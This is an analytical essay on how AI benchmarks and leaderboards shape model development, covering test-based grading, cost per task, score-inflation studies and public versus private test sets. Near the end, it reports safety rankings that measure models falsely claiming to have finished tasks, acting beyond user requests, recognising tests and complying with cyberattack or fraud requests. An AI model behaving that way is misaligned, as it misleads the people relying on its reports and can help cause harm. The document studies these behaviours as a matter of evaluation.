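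Tests also require little extra work. Programmers had already written the ones in SWE-bench for their own projects, whereas FrontierCode 2.0's 132 tasks must have taken maintainers more than 5,000 hours. A program can use tests to grade thousands of attempts during reinforcement learning, which makes them a practical reward for training. In May 2025, SWE-bench's creators released SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks with tests for training models.

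The same convenience makes a pass rate easier to optimize for than maintainers' opinions, as with the automatic metrics at WMT. This matters because tests don't cover everything a maintainer wants. The most practical arrangement is probably FrontierCode's, where tests check whether the code works and other criteria apply only if it does.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for any scoring method. Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the operator did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the operator would publish a second score for that part.

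The second score could help show whether some of a model's headline score came from remembered answers. A model that scores 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified passes 404 of the 500 tasks. Removing the flawed tasks, of which there are about 82, leaves 418. If the model passed none of the flawed tasks, it scores 97 percent on the rest. If it passed half of them, it scores 87 percent on the rest, and some of its headline score probably came from remembered answers. Outsiders can't make this calculation because OpenAI has not published the labels for individual tasks.

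Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1 percent on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5 percent for the previous model, but did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. A developer that uses a private benchmark can avoid contamination, but it can also pick whichever test shows the most progress, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

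The proposal would have exposed the faulty tests sooner, but it doesn't address the problem Marie found in September, when developers compared scores from different harnesses and settings. An audit trail would need to include the harness, the number of attempts, how the developer chose among them, and which tasks it left out. An audit trail also conflicts with keeping tasks secret. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to stop models from learning them, so outsiders can't check them in detail unless Cognition gives an independent auditor access.

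Leaderboard operators would probably also need to rank models by the clean score, because developers often quoted only SimpleQA's accuracy figure, even though the test also counts wrong answers.

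## Cost per task reported beside the score

Even a carefully audited pass rate doesn't show how much each solution cost to produce. Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests, now publish that cost beside the score, but they still rank models by the score. The cost of reaching a given score has nevertheless fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the estimate, which is faster than would be expected if developers improved only the numbers that determine their rank.

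### Price per token and cost per task

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, with one price for input (the user's request) and a higher one for output. Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before they answer. Users mostly don't see this reasoning, but they pay for it as output. The cost of one task is therefore

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price),

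and a benchmark's cost per task is the average over all its tasks. A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task if it uses many more of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave two models the same competition problem about the odds of winning a lottery, and both got it right.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
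| Output tokens used | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini's tokens cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.2's, but its bill was 2.5 times as high. The visible answers were about equally long, so the extra cost came from hidden reasoning tokens.

Models with lower list prices often cost more to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues compared every pair of eight models on nine sets of tasks, and the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8 percent of the comparisons. A revised version of the paper, with 12 sets of tasks, put the share at 32 percent.

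Cost per task is also flawed because it includes failed attempts, which makes a model that stops early look cheap. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, favours cost per completed task, which is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. Suppose one model costs 30 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs 50 cents and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the user can recognise a failure and try again, a completed task costs on average 60 cents with the first model and 56 cents with the second.

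### ARC Prize and the o3 preview

ARC Prize's tests, called ARC-AGI, consist of unfamiliar puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024 it tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 private puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, it used two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results, with cost estimates that it later revised:

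| Setting | Score | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | $27 |
| High compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The high setting used about 172 times as much compute to solve about 12 more puzzles. Each extra puzzle cost roughly $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

These dollar figures are rough because the preview never had a price. In spring 2025, ARC Prize raised its estimate for the high setting from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The higher estimate used the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, while the current figure of $4,560 uses o3-pro's prices. The ratio between the two settings is more reliable than either amount.

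When ARC Prize published the results, it announced that efficiency "is now a required metric when reporting performance". Its leaderboard plots each model's score against its cost per task, because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources to be part of intelligence. Cost also affected the ranking, since the public leaderboard accepted only runs that cost less than $10,000. The preview's higher score therefore didn't qualify, and it took first place with 75.7 percent.

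OpenAI had the expensive setting tested anyway. It may have wanted to learn how far extra compute could take the model, but it also presented the results in a livestreamed event. ARC Prize later described the preview as applying "near-max resources" to the benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the model differed from the version ARC Prize had tested. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41 percent at low compute and 53 percent at medium. As with Llama 4, customers couldn't buy the version that had earned the famous score, though OpenAI had at least called it a preview.

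The third test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI responded to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI said the settings improved both the score and efficiency, but put only the score in the title.

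In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model with and without this kind of support. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a total cost for every score (rounded to the nearest $1,000 in the table):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that keeps the model's reasoning | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
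| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the o3 preview, a higher score cost much more. Here, more reasoning effort made the whole run cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the standard harness, more effort also raised the score, so a developer optimizing only for the score would have reduced the cost too.

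All these runs cost more than $10,000. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems below that limit, so ARC Prize has apparently relaxed the only rule that let cost affect a model's place. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in that harness and 100 percent in the other. Faisal's (2026) news report on the results, *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores without the costs.

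### Cost per task at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis began reporting cost per task on June 16, 2026, with version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, and introduced time and tokens per task the same day (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Cost per task is the total cost of running a model through the index divided by the number of tasks. None of the three measures counts towards the index score.

A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) compared new models from SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI with models already on sale. The table includes some models from both groups.

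| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (new) | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (new) | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 (new) | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (new) | 51 | $0.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |

Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place by one point, at 2.6 times the cost of the model below it, so an expensive model can still win the ranking. The high price doesn't prove that Anthropic used more compute, since it may have charged a larger margin. Below first place, the new models were much cheaper than older ones with similar scores. The metric was only a few weeks old, so their developers can't have trained them in response to it. They could have set their prices with it in mind, but they had plenty of other reasons to undercut their rivals.

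In November GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's had. With the same number of tokens, its cost per task would have been 20 percent of Astra's, so it probably also used about a quarter fewer tokens, unless a discount for repeated input explains the rest. (The November costs can't be compared with July's. Version 5 of the index roughly doubled the cost of most models, as MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* (2026) points out.)

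OpenAI was second in the index, but Artificial Analysis also announced in its headline that OpenAI held most of the "Pareto frontier" for cost per task. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. A cheap model can therefore earn favourable publicity without coming near first place. Because Artificial Analysis made these comparisons itself, they are stronger evidence that developers compete on cost than that developers advertise it. Meta did advertise cost when it announced Llama 4, claiming the best ratio of performance to cost.

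### Falling costs and more expensive leaders

Epoch AI has the longest record of costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch's researchers found the cheapest way to reach various scores at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

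The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers, until competitors catch up, a kind of competition that doesn't require a leaderboard.

The dates also suggest that leaderboards had little to do with the decline. Roodman and Bye cite coarser evidence that costs have fallen at about this rate since November 2021. ARC Prize began requiring costs three years later, and Artificial Analysis introduced its per-task figure in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Artificial Analysis had been publishing token prices since at least April 2024. But if reporting costs publicly had been a major cause of the decline, costs should have fallen noticeably more slowly before anyone published them.

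Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition. They also found that the cost of running the leading models through a benchmark had risen by a factor of three to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because a given score gets cheaper to reach each year, but the leading models keep reaching higher scores, which takes larger models or longer reasoning.

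Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held constant, to see how much progress depended on spending. With cost held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast. Spending mattered much less on the mathematics and coding tests.

The rising cost of the leading models is consistent with developers prioritizing the headline score, since a ranking without a cost limit lets them raise their scores by using more compute. But some customers will pay for the best available answer, so developers could have spent just as much without any ranking.

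### Why customers reward lower costs

In the effort-splitting model, developers still work on a quality that has no weight on the leaderboard if customers pay for it. Sadeghi and colleagues' interviews show how this can work for cost. Five of the eight researchers chose models partly by cost, and one used free versions of most models and paid for a single subscription. Several settled for a model that was good enough for the job. Such customers have no reason to pay for a higher score, so developers have to compete on cost at every level of performance, including far below first place.

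Most of the researchers had barely heard of leaderboards, so a published cost figure could hardly have influenced their choices. Yet seven of them wanted such a figure, and one researcher called it "the most important one" of the missing metrics. The request is reasonable even from people who see their own bills, because they get the bill after choosing a model. Before choosing, they can usually see only the price per token, which Chen and colleagues say is what buyers typically compare.

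That habit gives developers a reason to cut the price per token while letting their models use more tokens. The price reversals are consistent with this, but developers may have lengthened their models' reasoning only to get better answers. There is no evidence that any of them did it to disguise the cost. Publishing cost per task makes the tactic less useful. A leaderboard could therefore affect how developers reduce costs, even if customers would have demanded reductions anyway.

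### How cost differs from hallucination and calibration

A customer sees the cost on every invoice but notices a false answer only after checking it, which they may never do. Calibration is even harder to judge, because measuring it takes many questions with known answers. Customers can therefore avoid an expensive model much more reliably than an overconfident one.

Developers also benefit directly from efficiency. A model that needs less computation for each task lets the company serve more customers with the same chips, whether or not it lowers its prices. The company can also use the saved computation for longer reasoning and get a higher score for the same money. Teaching a model to abstain, by contrast, usually lowers its accuracy, because the model withholds some answers that would have been correct.

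A developer can cut a price overnight without changing the model, but lowering the hallucination rate requires further training or at least different instructions. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss with their investors' money, so part of the decline may be a subsidy. A fall in cost per task is therefore weaker evidence of what developers trained for than a fall in the hallucination rate. The number of tokens per task is better evidence than cost, because a developer can't lower it just by changing the price.

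## Comparisons across many models and developers

Llama 4 and the fall in Google's hallucination rate are single episodes, and striking episodes get more attention than typical ones. Scores from many models can show whether developers generally do better on the tests they advertise than on other tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference and found no statistically significant sign of it. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, and the other three work at Epoch AI. The result is convenient for a developer, but the researchers published their code, so others can inspect the analysis.

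### One scale for models and benchmarks

Developers rarely test their models on the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to be useful. To compare models anyway, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They assumed that each score follows the formula

score = logistic(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the researchers fixed one benchmark, the anchor, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

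SWE-bench Verified shows how the formula works. With a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.1, the formula comes close to the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The same curve predicts scores for two Claude models. The capability value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for a setting with long reasoning.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 34% | 33.2% |
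| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 44% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 56% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 75% | 74.9% |

Both Claude models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own data, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimized more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

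A check of publications from eight large developers found no GeoBench scores, so Google probably did not improve on the benchmark to advertise its score. The improvement more likely came from Google's broader work on images and video. Anthropic did advertise its SWE-bench Verified score, but customer demand could also explain its strength in programming.

### The test for inflated scores

Ho and colleagues looked for inflated scores across the industry by dividing benchmarks into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of the eight developers had publicly reported a result on it. They kept only benchmarks released since 2024, so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which they compared with ten others.

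They then used each group of benchmarks separately to estimate each model's capability. If developers had overfitted their models or published only flattering results, the models should look more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. They did, by an average of 0.12 units. The researchers equate this with a sixth of a year's progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. On the SWE-bench curve above, this difference would raise a score from 50 to 56 percent.

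Chance could also produce a gap of this size, because any two groups of benchmarks will suit some models better than others. To test this, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each choice of anchor and measured the gap each time. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

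### What the test could have missed

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. If gaps from random splits are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the real gap would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant, depending on whether the researchers counted gaps in one direction or both. That is four to six months of progress, or 9 to 13 points for a model that scores 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which is much larger than the differences developers compete over.

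A more basic problem, which more benchmarks wouldn't solve, is that the test can only detect a boost that some models received and others didn't, so it could miss a shared boost of any size. Suppose that training for an advertised benchmark raises every model's apparent capability on it by g. The score becomes logistic(α × (C + g − D)), which is the same as logistic(α × (C − (D − g))). The program would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty and leave its estimates of capability almost unchanged. Using the same anchor for both groups doesn't help, because it fixes the scale but leaves the difficulty of every other benchmark free.

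The choice of data also makes inflation harder to detect. Ho and colleagues left out models heavily optimized for one benchmark, such as those run with the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. This is sensible for estimating general capability, but it removes some of the most likely cases of inflation. Epoch AI also ran three of the nine optimized-for benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, so developers could not have inflated those scores by choosing favorable settings, although overfitting could still have affected them.

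The "optimized-for" label is imprecise too. One report by one company is enough to label a benchmark as optimized-for by every developer. The label also ignores the overlap between similar tests. OSWorld counts as optimized-for and OSUniverse doesn't, though both test how well a model operates a computer. If a developer trained hard for OSWorld and its model improved on both, the two groups would show no gap, even though the developer had shaped its training to get a high OSWorld score.

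The study's main limitation as evidence about headline metrics is that it uses only one score per benchmark, usually accuracy or something close to it. It compares advertised benchmarks with unadvertised ones but doesn't compare a headline metric with secondary metrics on the same benchmark, so a developer that ignored hallucination, calibration and cost would easily pass the test.

The result is still evidence against the strong claim that some developers' scores on advertised benchmarks are mostly an illusion. If a few companies' scores had included a year's worth of illusory progress and other companies' scores had not, the gap between the two groups should have been larger.

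### Developers with different strengths

If every developer pursued the same headline score in the same way, their models might end up with the same strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues use a contest model to work out when this would happen. Each developer divides its effort among several capabilities to maximise

(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …) − cost of effort,

where P₁ is its average chance of beating a rival on the first capability and w₁ is the weight of that capability in the evaluation. If all developers are equally efficient at turning effort into every capability, the model has an equilibrium in which they build identical models.

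Developers can specialise even when the weights are equal. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two capabilities, each with a weight of ½. A developer's level on a capability is its efficiency on that capability times ln(1 + effort). Each developer is stronger on a different capability, with an efficiency of 1 on that one and ¼ on the other. A unit of effort costs 1/18.

Suppose each developer puts one unit of effort into its strength and none into its weakness. It is then ln 2 ahead on its strength, which gives it a ⅔ chance of winning there. A little more effort there would add to its payoff at a rate of 1/18 per unit, but the effort itself would subtract from the payoff at the same rate. On its weakness, more effort would add only 1/36 per unit, half of what it would subtract. Neither developer has a reason to change, so each ignores a capability that makes up half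 of the evaluation.

This qualifies the earlier calculation, in which a developer split its effort equally when qualities had equal weights. In that calculation, the first bit of effort on a neglected quality always brought a large improvement. In the contest model, that first effort may not be worthwhile, and the developer then relies on what it already does well.

Weights can also matter more than differences between developers. In another of the paper's examples, the two capabilities have weights of 0.35 and 0.65, and the two developers use very different methods. Both still end up with about 93 percent of their total capability in the more heavily weighted one. This result is what one would expect if the ranked number matters, but it can't be evidence that developers want to win on the weighted capabilities, because the model assumes they do.

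Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average level from their Arena category ratings. The remainders show where a developer is unusually strong or weak. For 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder kept the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, and Cohere relatively strong in creative writing. Google and Meta tended to be strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different cluster.

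The figure of 29 is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it seems, because a developer's best model often stays the same for several quarters. If relative strengths were random but changed with each new top model, a developer with four top models over the period would keep the same sign in a given category one time in eight. That would give 13 of 104 by chance, or 26 with three top models. The large developers released more models than that, so some of the differences probably persisted, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how many. Overall, specialisation grew and then shrank.

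Meanwhile the top of the ranking became crowded. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap to the 50th fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4. Usage spread out as well. On OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose by a factor of 2.7 from January 2025 to August 2026. (The effective number is four if four developers have equal shares, and lower if one of them dominates.)

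A shared ranking has therefore not made models interchangeable, which is evidence against the idea that one headline number determines everything developers do. It is weak evidence about whether developers favour that number over secondary metrics, because differences in developers' skill could keep their models distinct even if they all cared only about rank. The crowding could mean that developers are really catching up, or that most requests on the Arena have become so easy for good models that voters can hardly tell them apart.

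### Public and private questions

When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026, the top models looked much further apart. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 points in version 5. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models with released weights were 26 points behind the leader.

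Artificial Analysis had also raised the share of the index based on private test sets or held-out answers to 60 percent. It had already doubled the share to 40 percent in September, saying that the purpose was to prevent gaming. If developers of open-weight models had trained on public tests more than their rivals had, the move to private tests would have revealed it.

The individual scores don't support that explanation very well. The four tests the company describes as private or as having held-out answers make up 55 percent of the index. The rest of the private share must come from one of the tests weighted at 5 percent, so HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science must fall outside it. The table shows how much four of the nine tests contribute to the gap between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

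| Test | In the private share? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

More than half of the 12 points come from the two tests outside the private share. Kimi was also further behind on HLE-Diamond than on CritPt. If it had done well mainly by training on public questions, one would expect the opposite. However, it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is outside the private share, and did badly on FrontierCode, which is inside it.

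Terminal-Bench-Science complicates the comparison because it was new to the index, and developers have had little chance to train for a new test, even a public one. A proper comparison would need private and public questions of the same kind and age.

Scores are also generally more spread out in the new index. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart in version 4.3 and 29 points apart in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, since each comparison uses the same model at both settings. If gaps between different models grew by the same factors, the 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points without any gaming. The remaining 6 to 8 points could reflect overfitting or real weaknesses in science and software work that the old tests didn't measure.

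AA-Omniscience allows a cleaner comparison because its public and private questions test the same thing. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between models' net scores on the two sets, with an average difference of only 0.2 points. This is weak evidence that developers had not trained on the public questions, because the company had just released those questions and had selected them to give results similar to the private set's. The close match is a useful baseline for detecting contamination later.

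A correlation that high can also hide advantages for individual developers. If net scores across the 86 models had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave typical differences of about 3 points for individual models.

The switch from the old questions to the new ones is more informative. Version 1.1 removed the old public questions, which had made up a tenth of the original test. If a model had memorised all the public answers but had a net score of 0 on the private questions, its net score on the whole test would have fallen from 10 to 0. Net scores actually fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6, and part of that fall must have come from removing questions that had become too easy. Most developers therefore gained little or nothing from the public questions, even while the test counted towards the index.

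### Safety results that developers publish

Developers can also favour headline metrics by choosing which results to report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, checked which of 18 benchmarks developers reported results for with seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nine of the benchmarks measure general capability, and the other nine measure safety and responsible AI, on subjects such as bias, resistance to misuse and factual accuracy.

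| | Capability benchmarks | Safety and responsibility benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Results reported, out of 63 possible | 36 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The difference is large, but the choice of benchmarks exaggerates it. The capability list consists of tests that had become standard in announcements, so developers were bound to report many of them. Most of the safety tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer may have moved on to newer ones. The count may also miss some results. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 gave its accuracy on SimpleQA, according to the *Nature* paper on hallucination, yet the table has no SimpleQA result for that model. (Google may have used a revised version of the test.)

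Developers seem to publish the kinds of results that rankings use. Stanford HAI notes that sites such as Artificial Analysis and Arena mostly evaluate reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. But this doesn't show that rankings influence what developers publish, since what developers publish may instead influence the rankings. Models are also hard to rank on some safety qualities, since a definition of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital.

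### New rankings for safety

Since October 2026, both companies have introduced safety rankings separate from their main ones. Arena's Alignment Index measures three kinds of misbehaviour: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models recognise them as tests. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Artificial Analysis's main index.

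On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index based on five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. The non-hallucination part of the company's main index has no such protection. The Safety Index leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. Its partners include NVIDIA and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

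Two days later, Arena published a ranking of how often models acting as agents carry out dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), another Chinese report, Arena took 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15 percent of the runs, with rates ranging from 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

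On average, models complied with 28.8 percent of the requests at least once in five attempts, nearly twice the rate for single runs. Someone with bad intentions can ask again, so the five-attempt rate is a better measure of the danger.

All three rankings are too new to have affected training. They will also be hard to classify, because a refusal rate doesn't affect a model's place in the main index but largely determines the order in the Safety Index, where a developer that ranks first can advertise it. If refusals improve over the next year, one would need to know which ranking developers cared about before counting the improvement as evidence for or against the claim.

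### Law, customers and internal policy

The best argument against treating unreported results as evidence of neglect is that developers do safety work for reasons other than rankings. Stanford HAI similarly notes that developers run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods the company uses, none of which requires a public leaderboard: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

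Regulation also gives developers' customers a reason to care about responsible AI. In a business survey for the AI Index, 60 percent of organisations said the European Union's data protection law influenced their responsible AI practices, and only 12 percent said no regulation did. These are mostly companies that use AI rather than develop it, but they can pass their requirements on to the developers they buy from.

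The first results of Arena's agent ranking support the reply in part. Developers trained all 15 models before the ranking existed, so the prospect of a higher rank could not have motivated them. Thinking Machines still released a model that refused nearly every dangerous request. The range from 3.6 to 44.2 percent suggests that, without a ranking, safety depends heavily on each company's own policy. Similarly, several leading models earned good ratings on AILuminate, a safety test, under ordinary conditions, but all the models did worse when testers tried to get around their safeguards.

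The reply is therefore a convincing objection to judging safety work by published benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence that rankings make no difference, because law and internal policy leave a company much freer to decide how far to go. It also doesn't address what companies choose to advertise, and they clearly prefer to advertise capability scores.

Reliance on internal work makes the claim harder for outsiders to test. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes in the companies or questions the index covers may explain part of the fall, but a public score for openness was evidently not enough to keep companies open. Training data, which would show most directly what the companies had optimized for, was among the largest gaps in disclosure.
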